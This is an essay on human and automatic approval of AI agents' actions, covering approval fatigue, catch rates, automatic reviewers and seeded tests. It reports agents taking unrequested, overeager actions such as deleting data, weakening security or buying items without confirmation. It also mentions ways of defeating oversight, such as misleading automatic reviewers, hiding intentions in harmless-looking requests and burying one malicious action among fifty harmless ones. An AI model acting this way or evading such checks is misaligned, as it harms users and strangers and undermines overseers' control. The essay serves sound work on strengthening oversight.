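In this study, testers rarely caught bad commands that the automatic reviewer missed. The reviewer missed 116, and testers refused only six of them. At their usual rate, testers would have refused about 16, so the commands the reviewer missed were apparently harder for people to catch too. The reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers approved. Together, they would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the reviewer alone.

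There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Anthropic sells the product that contains the reviewer. It doesn't report in its post how many harmless commands the reviewer blocked in this study, and a reviewer that blocked nearly everything would score well too. The participants are described as professional testers in the text but as developers in a chart caption that Willison reproduces, so it is unclear how many could read every command. Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous prompt. Unless the timing was random, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

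The test environment matters most. Testers have little reason to worry about a command that wipes a disk if the disk belongs to a research vendor and holds none of their own work. People guarding their own files would probably check more carefully. Approvers in live experiments may be more like the testers, though, because a bad email has little effect on them and instead affects the recipient, such as a clerk at a dairy.

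Anthropic also reports that in ordinary use, its customers approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the roughly 93 per cent that scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?* quotes from an earlier Anthropic post. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because if 97 of 100 requests are harmless, a perfect approver also approves 97. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code proposes, so they are evidently willing to say no. A plan describes the work in ordinary language and comes when the user has an opinion about it, whereas a permission prompt shows a line of code in the middle of a job. The 39 per cent doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous plans either, since they presumably rejected many plans because they wanted something else.

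### The browser game

Alex Wauters published a browser game in which the player has 60 seconds to approve or deny a coding agent's commands. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, on scalex.dev, covers 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays. The average player missed about a third of the threats. Players let through 11.7 per cent of the obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the machine, but 35 per cent of the commands that read files outside the project, such as stored passwords.

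Players most often missed the command "npm run analyze", approving it 64.7 per cent of the time. It runs whatever script the project's settings file lists under the name "analyze". In the game, that script sent data to an outside server, and players could see its text in the agent's log just above the prompt. Players missed the game's three commands of this kind, which had familiar names but ran harmful scripts, 52.5 per cent of the time, compared with 28.4 per cent for the other commands that stole data or ran hostile code. A shop's approver could make the same mistake with a request titled "Send weekly supplier update" if the 40 recipients were listed in a box above the button.

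Players also blocked many safe commands. They refused 45 per cent of requests to clear out old build files and 59 per cent of requests to download software packages from a company's internal server. The player caught every threat in about 35 per cent of sessions, but in only 21 per cent of all sessions did the player do so while blocking no more than one safe command in five. A catch rate therefore means little without the share of good requests that the approver lets through, because an approver who rejects everything also catches every threat.

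Threats were probably easier to spot in the game than in real approval work, because about 34 per cent of the commands were threats and players knew that their job was to find them. But players had only a minute, and the game froze for a few seconds after each mistake, which made it harder. Wauters points out that the game was not an academic study. The results are more useful for comparing one kind of threat with another than for predicting how many threats an approver would miss at work.

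Both tests concern code, and a short name can hide what code does. Almost anyone can understand an order for 24 cartons of chocolate milk, so approvers might do better with purchases and emails.

### People supervising shopping and email agents

Approvers did somewhat better on everyday tasks, but they still missed many bad requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the tasks the user had set, and seven went beyond them. One group of 34 people had to approve or deny every action. They approved 94 per cent of the necessary actions and 40 per cent of the others, so their catch rate was about 60 per cent.

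Eleven of the 34 people approved a $25 airport lounge pass that nobody had asked for, and 12 approved $12 of travel insurance. Seven let the assistant announce publicly that the user was travelling. Thirty approved a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would consider helpful. Excluding that call, people approved 32 per cent of the unrequested actions. They spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. No real money was at stake, so they may have been more relaxed than they would be with their own money.

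In a smaller study, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 unpaid volunteers to review requests from agents that handled email, documents and procurement. Each person judged 12 requests, six of which violated an explicit restriction set by the user. With an ordinary approval prompt that briefly described the action, people approved 55 per cent of the bad requests.

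Supervision looks more useful in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study in which 22 people dealt with websites designed to manipulate visitors. On some sites they worked alone, and on others they watched a recording of the agent Operator doing the task and could pause it or reject what it did. People supervising the agent avoided ten of the 16 kinds of manipulation more often than people working alone, four equally often and two less often. For example, they avoided harmful default settings in 80 per cent of cases, compared with 33 per cent for people working alone. They also nearly always examined the agent's work when it asked for confirmation, such as before placing an order. These results are encouraging for approval of purchases, but each percentage is based on only about a dozen people. Part of the improvement also came from participants often ending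 the task when the agent did something unexpected, which in a shop would stop some good orders too.

People do much worse if nothing prompts them to check. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 participants used agents for jobs such as answering email or choosing a train, without knowing that the researchers had tampered with the agents. The travel agent, for instance, inflated the price of one option to steer the user to another company. Participants noticed something odd in 8.6 per cent of cases when they saw only a general disclaimer at the start, and in 25 per cent when an alert interrupted them if the agent's output was suspicious. They reported what they had noticed in a questionnaire after the tasks, so these are not catch rates, but they are relevant because an approver who notices nothing has no reason to refuse.

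Four of the studies measured how many bad requests people stopped at an approval prompt.

| Study | Who decided | What they judged | Bad requests | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | Coding commands | One per session | 13.6% |
| Wauters's game | Visitors to a website | Coding commands, for one minute | About 34% | About 66% |
| Yan, every action approved | 34 people outside the software industry | Email, travel and purchases | 39% | About 60% |
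| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 volunteers | Email, documents and procurement | 50% | 45% |

Averaging these rates would be meaningless because they come from different tasks and different definitions of "bad". But the lowest rate comes from the only study in which bad requests were rare, as they should be in a working shop.

### Repeated prompts and habituation

Approval fatigue resembles habituation, the psychologists' term for responding less to something as it recurs. Approvers read the first permission prompt because it is new, but the fiftieth looks like the 49 before it, all of which were fine. The drop from 17 to 5 per cent in Anthropic's study fits this explanation. In Wauters's game, players got better over the first few commands and then worse towards the end, but the running clock could also explain this.

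*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects over about seven months. Reviewers approved 27.9 per cent of submissions in the first tenth of each person's reviews and 42.4 per cent in the last tenth. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 per cent over the same stretch, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

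Reviewers may have approved the agents' code more often because it had improved, which would be sensible. All four of the main agents received updates that year. General leniency doesn't explain the increase, because approval of code written by people fell in the same projects during those months. Submission size doesn't explain it either, because the agents' submissions had not become smaller.

Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation because the reviewers who became more approving also commented less. They argue that a reviewer with good reason to trust the code would approve more of it but inspect it just as closely. This argument is weak, because I'd expect even a careful reviewer to comment less on better code. The study is good evidence that approval rises with experience, but it can't establish that the extra approvals were mistakes, because nobody measured how many of the approved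 submissions were faulty.

Fewer prompts don't guarantee more careful decisions, either. Another group in Yan's study first set a standing rule (allow, ask or never) for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. Most chose "ask". They then saw an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 for the group that approved everything. Yet they approved 67 per cent of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The two groups aren't strictly comparable, because the rules determined which prompts each person saw. Setting a rule may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the study did not test this.

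### Rare bad requests

People also miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) describes a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which participants searched images for a target. They missed 7 per cent of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. Other researchers have since found the same effect with letters, road hazards, luggage scans and mammograms. Training does not remove it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies in which it also affected professional radiologists and airport screeners.

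The usual explanation is that when targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report one, although their ability to tell a target from a harmless item stays about the same. By this account, an approver who has just seen 99 good emails could still recognise a bad one, but stops reading earlier and accepts doubtful sentences more readily.

Approvers also seem more likely to miss the kinds of fault that occur rarely. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes an airport-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. A shop's approver who corrects a wrong quantity every week may therefore keep catching wrong quantities but miss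 a hidden subscription that appears only once a year.

Checking identity documents is closer to judging requests than searching an image is, because the checker has to accept or reject each document. In *You shall not pass*, participants made more errors on whichever case was rarer. They accepted too many documents showing the wrong person when only 20 per cent did, and rejected too many showing the right person when only 20 per cent did. Fewer than 1 per cent of documents at a real checkpoint are probably fake, so the researchers expect more misses there than in their experiments.

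Kunar and colleagues let participants take back an answer during the next trial, because some misses in such experiments are only hasty key presses. An approver who clicks "approve" too quickly on an email usually can't take back the approval.

All this suggests that tests in which a third or half of the requests are bad overstate how well approvers would do at work. If the shop's agent submits 200 emails a week and two of them are bad, the catch rate from a test with 50 per cent bad requests is probably higher than the rate the shop would get.

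### Trust and missing context

An approver who trusts the agent may check its report of the work instead of the result. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues asked 12 employees of a large technology firm to use a web agent for tasks such as putting a pizza in an online cart. One participant also wanted side dishes. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items as added, but the cart contained two.

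In the team's later studies, people judged whether an agent had answered a question correctly. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's approach was "reasonable", but an agent can choose sensible steps and still make a mistake carrying them out. The team then built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but they were not noticeably more accurate overall, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Each study had only 12 participants, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

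Trust was also related to what people noticed in the study of manipulated agents. Participants who noticed something had started with an average trust of 3.68 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.96 for the others. Participants with advanced coding experience noticed slightly less than the rest, though the difference could be due to chance. Li and colleagues suggest that experts concentrate on the quality of the agent's output and take its process for granted.

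An agent's choice can also narrow what the approver looks at. Several participants in the study of manipulative websites examined only the product that Operator had picked. One accepted the bin bags it chose, then looked at the site again later and decided they might be too small.

Even a suspicious approver can't catch a fault that the request doesn't show. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the full invoice data into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary. The approver can see the problem only by connecting the file to the earlier copying step and the user's instruction.

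The researchers tested how much such information helps by giving each group of 20 people a different display.

| What the approver saw | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
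| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Better information cut the misses by more than half, so missing context is one of the better-supported causes. The difference between the last two displays could be due to chance. People with the best display still approved about a quarter of the bad requests, in a test where half the requests were bad.

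Some approvers in the agent experiments lacked the facts, while others had them on the screen and did not use them. In Wauters's game, for example, most players approved a harmful script that was visible to them.

### Pressure to keep work moving

Approvers notice the delay from each check at once, but the harm from a bad approval may never reach them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, accepting the risk because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. These reports don't show how often automatic approval goes well, but they show why people choose it. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched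 off, which suggests that the choice is common.

People who keep the prompts on adjust how closely they read them. The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) varied their attention with the risk, the task's complexity, their trust in the agent and the time they had. This is a reasonable way to use limited attention, but it fails if a dangerous request looks routine. People absorbed in a task may not make that judgement at all. One participant in the study of manipulated agents noticed no risk alerts because "I was more focused on solving problems".

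If a shop's agent in a live experiment submits 200 emails a week and the approver spends 33 seconds on each, as people did with the best display in the table above, approval takes nearly two hours a week. At eight seconds each, the pace in Yan's study, it takes less than half an hour. A researcher with other work to do will tend towards the faster pace. Rejecting a request also creates more work, because the approver has to write a reason and then read the agent's next attempt.

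### Multiplying recall by the catch rate

If a team relies on the agent to ask for approval, a bad action is stopped only when the agent asks and the approver then refuses. The share of bad actions stopped is therefore the product of two rates:

protection = confirmation recall × catch rate

Suppose an agent attempts 100 bad actions and asks for approval for 92 of them, matching the 92 per cent recall that OpenAI measured for Operator. An approver who catches 13.6 per cent of those requests stops about 12.5 per cent of all the bad actions. Another 79 or 80 go ahead with approval, and eight go ahead without anyone having seen them. To achieve the 90 per cent reduction in risk that OpenAI reported, approvers would have to catch about 98 per cent of the bad requests, and none of the studies above found a catch rate close to that.

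| Catch rate | Where it comes from | Protection at 92% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 97.8% | The rate needed for a 90% reduction | 90% |
| 75.8% | Hossain and colleagues, best display | 70% |
| 60% | Yan, every action approved | 55% |
| 45% | Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 41% |
| 13.6% | Anthropic, all testers | 12.5% |
| 5% | Anthropic, after 50 or more prompts | 4.6% |

Protection cannot exceed the lower of two rates, how often the agent asks before a bad action (recall) and how often the approver then catches it. With a catch rate of 13.6 per cent, an agent that always asked would raise protection by only about one percentage point, to 13.6 per cent. A software gate can bring recall close to 100 per cent for the actions it covers, but it has the same limit because the approver still has to recognise the bad ones.

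Multiplying the two rates gives only rough estimates, because they come from tests with different people, agents and definitions of "bad". OpenAI measured recall with a browsing agent on consumer tasks, and Anthropic measured the catch rate with testers checking coding commands. The calculation also gives a $12 insurance policy the same weight as a ruined database.

It also assumes that the agent asks about bad actions as often as good ones. It may not. Operator bought Fowler eggs without asking him to confirm, though he had never requested the purchase. If an agent tends not to ask in the same confusing situations where it makes mistakes, the product overstates the protection.

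The two rates are not independent, because an agent that asks more often tires its approver sooner. With Anthropic's figures, protection is about 16 per cent when an agent asks 92 per cent of the time and a fresh approver catches 17 per cent of bad requests. It falls to 5 per cent when the agent always asks and its tired approver catches only 5 per cent.

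## Keeping approval from becoming a formality

If approvers get worse as requests pile up, a team may get more protection by sending them fewer. Turan (2026) simulated this trade-off in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. A language model scored 125 coding actions for risk, and every action above a chosen threshold went to a simulated reviewer. In one version, the reviewer made no mistakes on the first 25 requests, then lost two percentage points of reliability with each further request, to a minimum of 20 per cent. The share of dangerous actions that got through was 57 per cent when the reviewer judged every action, but 42 per cent when it judged only the riskiest 64 per cent, even though some dangerous actions then ran without review.

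The result follows from the decline that Turan assumed, so it isn't evidence about people. The closest evidence from people is the drop from 17 to 5 per cent in Anthropic's test of paid testers. It shows that long queues are associated with poor attention, but not how much attention a shorter queue would restore.

### Asking less often

The simplest way to shorten the queue is to sort actions by risk beforehand and hold fewer of them for approval. This helps only if the sorting decides what happens without asking the person again. In Yan's simulated day of errands, the people who wrote standing rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, a person approved 133 and 15 ran automatically. The group's block rate for unrequested actions was 20 percentage points lower than that of people who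 reviewed every action one at a time. Writing rules also didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing them.

A team should therefore decide as much as it can while writing the list, and use "ask" only when the answer depends on details that nobody can know in advance.

Tired users tend to make the opposite mistake and allow too much. Anthropic found that by June 2026, nearly half of the active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to let almost anything through. For the shop, an equivalent rule would be "allow all email to suppliers". Somebody might write it to avoid approving every order confirmation, but it would also let the agent send a first message to any firm it regards as a supplier without approval.

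Software could also learn the rules from past decisions. Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data an assistant could share, and built a model that predicted their answers with 85.1 per cent accuracy, or 94.4 per cent when limited to high-confidence predictions. They did not test purchases or messages. A shop's approval log is also less reliable training data than questionnaire answers, because it includes hasty clicks, and a model trained on those would learn to approve carelessly. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving.

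### Approving plans and batches

A person can also decide on several actions at once. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes approval of single actions as "already showing strain" and lists reviewing plans before execution among the alternatives. The main evidence for reviewing plans is that Claude Code users reject them far more often than permission prompts, though nobody has reported what share of bad plans users catch.

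To request quotes from six dairies, for example, the shop's agent could submit one email text, six addresses and a reason for choosing each dairy. The approver checks the text once and the recipients one by one, and the gate then sends exactly those six emails. A seventh dairy, a follow-up or a changed sentence needs a new request.

A batch is a set of unrelated requests that the approver handles in one sitting, for example at four o'clock each day. Batching spares the approver interruptions and makes some faults easier to see, such as two emails to the same dairy. It also makes clicking "approve all" tempting, so the screen should require a decision on each item. None of the studies of approvers tested batches, so the effect of batching on the catch rate is unknown.

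### Automatic review at OpenAI

An automatic reviewer can decide most requests in place of the human approver. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the one that OpenAI released in April for Codex, its coding agent. Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands, but has no network access. Previously, it had to ask the user before doing anything outside the sandbox, unless the user had switched the restrictions off. With Auto-review, a separate agent decides instead, considering what the user asked for, the environment, the security policy and the action's likely effects.

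OpenAI illustrates the result with 10,000 actions from its own use of Codex:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, with no review | 9,280 |
| Went to Auto-review | 720 |
| Approved by Auto-review | 713 |
| Denied by Auto-review | 7 |
| Continued by a safer route after denial | 4 |
| Stopped and asked the user after denial | 3 |

The user was therefore interrupted three times instead of 720. The sandbox had dealt with about 93 per cent of the actions before any review. This would be harder to match in a live experiment, because much of the activity under study takes place outside any sandbox.

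These counts measure how convenient the reviewer is, not how safe. OpenAI's real traffic contains too few dangerous actions to test safety, so the company also used invented ones. The reviewer denied 90.3 per cent of the invented "overeager" actions, in which the agent goes beyond its instructions by, for example, sending data somewhere unintended, weakening security or doing something irreversible.

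Auto-review also approved 99.1 per cent of a sample of real requests to leave the sandbox that users had already approved. The figure therefore measures agreement with users, including any who approved them without paying attention.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review "should not be treated as a guarantee of security". In tests, people and automated attackers misled it into approving commands it should have refused. It never sees what Codex does inside the sandbox, and a model hiding its intentions could still write a request that looked harmless.

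Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a worse result from real cases. Auto mode's reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve something. It still missed 17 per cent of 52 overeager actions that agents had attempted in employees' sessions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent.

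In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. A user who says "Clean up the PR" is asking the agent to tidy a proposed code change, but hasn't authorised it to overwrite the project's history. In the shop, a customer who asks for cheaper milk hasn't authorised emails to every dairy in the country. A human approver could make the same mistake, but could also check with the customer.

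### Anthropic's comparison of real sessions

Anthropic has also compared manual approval with automatic review in ordinary use. It took Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Deleting rows from a company's live database, for example, scored seven out of ten for harm. In 6.3 per cent of manually approved sessions, the agent took an action at least that harmful that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of automatically reviewed sessions. Manual sessions also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

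Both percentages describe flagged sessions only. If, for example, the safety systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 automatic ones, about six of the flagged manual sessions and seven of the flagged automatic ones would contain serious harm, and automatic review would look slightly worse. Anthropic doesn't report how often its systems flagged each kind of session, so the percentages don't show which kind of review has the lower overall rate of serious harm.

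Users also chose between manual and automatic review, and some switch to manual when the stakes are high. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who leaves automatic review on for most work but checks every action himself when the agent is changing live infrastructure. Anthropic recommends the same for high-stakes changes. If many users do this, manual sessions contain more opportunities for serious harm, regardless of who approves the actions. The comparison supports the view that manual approval often fails in practice, but it can't measure how much harm automatic review prevented.

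Willison accepted that automatic review is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. He wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that its system also resists malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that automatic review would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The data it published with the change cover only Claude Code, so they are weak evidence of how well the reviewer judges an email or a grocery order.

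Experimenters who use these products should check the settings after every update, because a new default can remove the human approver without anyone on the team deciding to. They can also use an explicit "ask" rule to require a person's approval for particular tools. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* says that such a rule takes effect before the automatic reviewer sees the action, and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* says that no mode automatically approves a tool under such a rule. A team could put its email tool under an "ask" rule and leave file edits to the reviewer.

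### Messages to strangers

Automatic reviewers for coding agents mainly protect the user by checking for leaked secrets, deleted data, weakened security and actions the user didn't ask for. AI Village's thank-you email to Rob Pike had none of these faults, and it fit the agents' goal exactly. A reviewer that considered the user's wishes but not the recipient's would have had good reason to approve the email, but Pike objected to it.

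A team could write a different policy for its reviewer, such as "block any first message unless the recipient would clearly want it". This might work, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's recall figures wouldn't apply. Yan's results also suggest that automatic review's large advantage over people in coding may not carry over to everyday tasks. The group with automatic review blocked roughly 54 per cent of the unrequested actions, compared with about 60 per cent for people who approved each action themselves.

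For now, letting an automatic reviewer reject messages to strangers but not approve them is safer. The reviewer could return drafts that invent an address, make an unsupported claim or don't mention that the sender is an AI, and pass the rest to a person. That person then has less to read, and someone still sees every message before it reaches a stranger.

If the reviewer removes most of the bad drafts, the approver will rarely see one, and people are more likely to miss problems they rarely see. The approver may also assume that anything still in the queue is fine. A label such as "automatic checks passed" would encourage that assumption, so it is better to leave it off the screen and list the claims that still need checking.

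### Limits, reasons and second approvers

Even a well-sorted queue can be too long for one sitting. Limiting the number of requests per sitting is a reasonable response to the decline that Anthropic measured, but no study has tested such a limit or found the best number. A team might start with 40 and adjust once it has its own results. Requests above the limit have to wait or go to another approver, because approving them automatically would make it easiest for a bad email to get out on a busy day.

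A limit also makes it harder for someone to wear the approver down on purpose. In one of Turan's simulations, an attacker hid a malicious action behind 50 harmless ones, and the tired reviewer approved it about 40 per cent of the time. Some of the shop's customers would enjoy tricking its agent, and they could do something similar with 50 small requests for sweets.

For consequential actions, the approver can also write a short reason before approving. For a first email to a dairy, it might be "Their website invites enquiries from shops, and Mei wants a second price." An approver who can't give a reason has grounds to refuse. Writing one also makes approving about as much work as rejecting, which already needs a written explanation.

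There is little evidence that requiring written reasons helps. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) mentions government programmes that require a written justification and a supervisor's approval when staff overrule an algorithm, and lists both measures among those that still need evaluation. An approval gate would instead need a written reason when the reviewer agrees with the software.

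Green finds more support for asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. The shop's approver could look at the stock count and write down how many cartons to buy, then open the agent's request. This takes too long for routine orders but suits a $500 one. Written reasons can also become a formality. If the log contains "looks fine" 30 times, the team can't tell whether the approver checked any of those requests.

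A second approver adds the most work, so it makes sense only for the few actions that could do the worst damage, such as a public statement in the organisation's name. If two people each catch 70 per cent of bad requests and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 9 per cent (0.3 × 0.3). But their mistakes are probably related, because a fault that is hard for one person to see is usually hard for the next. Similarly, Anthropic's testers rarely caught the commands that its automatic reviewer had missed.

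The second person should decide without seeing the first decision, and ideally from different information. Otherwise each may rely on the other to have read the email properly. One could read it as the dairy's clerk would, while the other checks its claims against the sales records.

### Signs of rubber-stamping

The proposal log provides three quick indicators of whether approvers are still paying attention, though a careful approver can trigger any of them.

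The approval rate is the easiest measure to calculate, but a high rate is hard to interpret because it may only reflect a good agent. Differences between reviewers and changes over time are more informative. If Ana approves 85 per cent of requests and Joris approves 99 per cent from the same queue, or if Ana's rate rises from 85 to 97 per cent in a month while the agent stays the same, somebody should look at a sample of the decisions.

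The time an approver takes to decide can show that they didn't read the whole request. A 150-word email takes about 40 seconds to read at ordinary speed, so someone who approves it after four seconds can't have read it all. A long time proves much less, because the approver may have been doing something else. The share of decisions made too quickly for the approver to have read the request is therefore more useful than the average time. Forcing approvers to wait before they can click would lower that share without making anyone read.

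The edit rate is the share of requests that the approver changes before approving. If an agent's drafts usually need small corrections and the edits suddenly stop, either the agent has improved or the approver has stopped reading closely. The team can find out which by having someone else review 20 of the approved drafts. It shouldn't set a target for edits, because approvers would make trivial changes to meet it.

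### Measuring the catch rate with seeded tests

A seeded test directly measures how often an approver catches bad requests. The team writes a request it knows is bad and places it in the approver's queue among the real ones. The software marks the request so that it can never take effect, even if the approver accepts it. The team should check that this block works with a harmless example before relying on it.

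Good tests resemble the agent's real mistakes. The shop's team could take requests that approvers have already rejected and change the details. One test could include a hidden subscription, another an invented sales figure, and a third a message to a dairy that has asked for no more messages. Obvious faults, such as an order for 10,000 cartons, would overstate how well the approver catches mistakes. The test requests should arrive at unpredictable times, including late in a long session.

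Approvers should know that the team runs these tests, but not when. They should learn the result soon after each one, while they still remember what they looked at. The agent shouldn't receive the decision, because it never made the request and might change its plans in response. The team also needs to label the tests in the log, or they will later look like the agent's own mistakes.

Suppose an approver catches 14 of 20 seeded requests, a catch rate of 70 per cent. With so few tests, luck matters a great deal. One standard way to estimate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, where p is the observed rate, n is the number of tests and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence:

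(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.7 and n = 20, this is (0.796 ± 0.223) ÷ 1.192, or roughly 48 to 85 per cent. The team can be fairly confident that its approver does better than the 13.6 per cent in Anthropic's test, but it can't tell whether the approver misses half the bad requests or one in six. With 56 catches in 80 tests, the rate is still 70 per cent, but the interval narrows to about 59 to 79 per cent. At two tests a week, 80 tests take 40 weeks, so a small experiment may have to combine the results of several approvers.

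The interval accounts only for chance, not for tests that are easier than real mistakes or for the extra alertness of people who know that tests are coming. That alertness is a benefit of testing if it lasts, but because of it the measured rate may not hold after the tests stop. The team should also count the good requests that the approver refuses.

### Ten hours of approval or two

Once a team has measured the catch rate, it can estimate whether a shorter queue is worth the risk. Suppose an experiment produces 400 outbound actions a week, of which 10 are bad, and the 80 riskiest actions include eight of the bad ones. Each approval takes 90 seconds. The team can hold all 400 actions for approval or only the 80 riskiest.

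| | Hold all 400 | Hold the riskiest 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Approver's time | 10 hours | 2 hours |
| Bad actions in the queue | 10 | 8 |
| Catch rate | 13.6% | 70% (assumed) |
| Bad actions stopped | 1.4 | 5.6 |
| Bad actions approved by mistake | 8.6 | 2.4 |
| Bad actions nobody reviews | 0 | 2 |

Holding a fifth of the actions stops four times as many bad ones as holding them all, and saves eight hours. Nearly all of this advantage comes from the assumed rise in the catch rate. If the approver caught 13.6 per cent of the bad requests in the short queue as well, the team would stop only 1.1 of them, fewer than by holding everything. The short queue stops more than holding everything only if its catch rate passes 17 per cent. The catch rate in the long queue could also be higher than the team assumes. At 60 per cent, the rate in Yan's study, the approver would stop six bad actions there, slightly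 more than in the short queue. The team should therefore run seeded tests on its own queue before it stops holding the other 320 actions.

Approval also depends on sorting out the right actions to hold. If the 80 held actions had included only two of the bad ones, even a perfect approver would have stopped just two. Reviewing a random sample of the unheld actions each week would show whether the sorting still works.

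The figure of 10 bad actions in 400, or 2.5 per cent, is plausible for a strong recent model. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) tested 24 models on 690 tasks in a simulated office with a calendar, an inbox and customer records. Claude Opus 4.8 caused a harmful side effect, such as an email to the wrong person, in 2.5 per cent of the tasks, and Claude Fable 5 did so in 1.9 per cent. In 2024, GPT-4 did so in 26 per cent of tasks on an earlier version of the test.

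These rates are per task, and a task may involve several outbound actions or none, so the rate per action could be lower or higher. Styles and Miller note that a real workplace is messier than theirs and that newer models may have seen the public test during training, both of which make the results look better. Their test checks whether the agent did what the user asked, so a correctly addressed email that the recipient never wanted would count as a success.

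The choice of model can matter more than the design of the approval queue. GPT-5.4-mini, a cheaper model, caused harmful side effects in 30.3 per cent of the tasks. At that rate, 400 actions would include about 121 bad ones, and an approver who caught 70 per cent of them would still let about 36 through. A team in that position needs to improve the agent before it works on improving the approver.

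### Who takes the blame

Critics of human oversight argue that approval can do harm even when everyone follows the procedure. Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do the checking these policies expect of them. In his view, the policies also make faulty systems look safe enough to use and shift blame from the leaders who chose a system to the staff who operate it.

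In one of his examples, Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a mistaken facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the companies that supplied the technology blamed its users. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The investigators should have checked the match more carefully, but they hadn't made the decision to use such an unreliable system.

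In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, attention soon turned to the safety driver, who faced possible criminal charges. Investigators found that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's built-in emergency braking was off while Uber's system was driving.

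Elish doesn't claim that operators always take the blame. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press and investigators blamed its software. By the time the accidents became public, months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

An approver in a live experiment could easily end up in the safety driver's position. Suppose a research assistant approves 200 emails a week between other duties, and one email upsets a stranger. The team can truthfully say that a person approved every message and that the assistant made a mistake, even though somebody else gave the agent its goal, let it write to strangers and allowed eight seconds for each decision. The Zurich researchers also cited their manual review of every comment when they defended their Reddit experiment, though the review hadn't addressed the main objection to the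 experiment.

A faulty check can still be better than none. Human review stopped the vending machine agent's email to MIT, and a required human step prevented an order for the $5 MacBooks. Much of Green's evidence also concerns the harder task of judging predictions from software that may predict better than people do, whereas a shop's approver can look in the storeroom. Green doesn't want to let the algorithms run alone. He proposes that an agency show, before it adopts a system, that the system suits the task and that people can actually oversee it. The public would then have to approve that justification.

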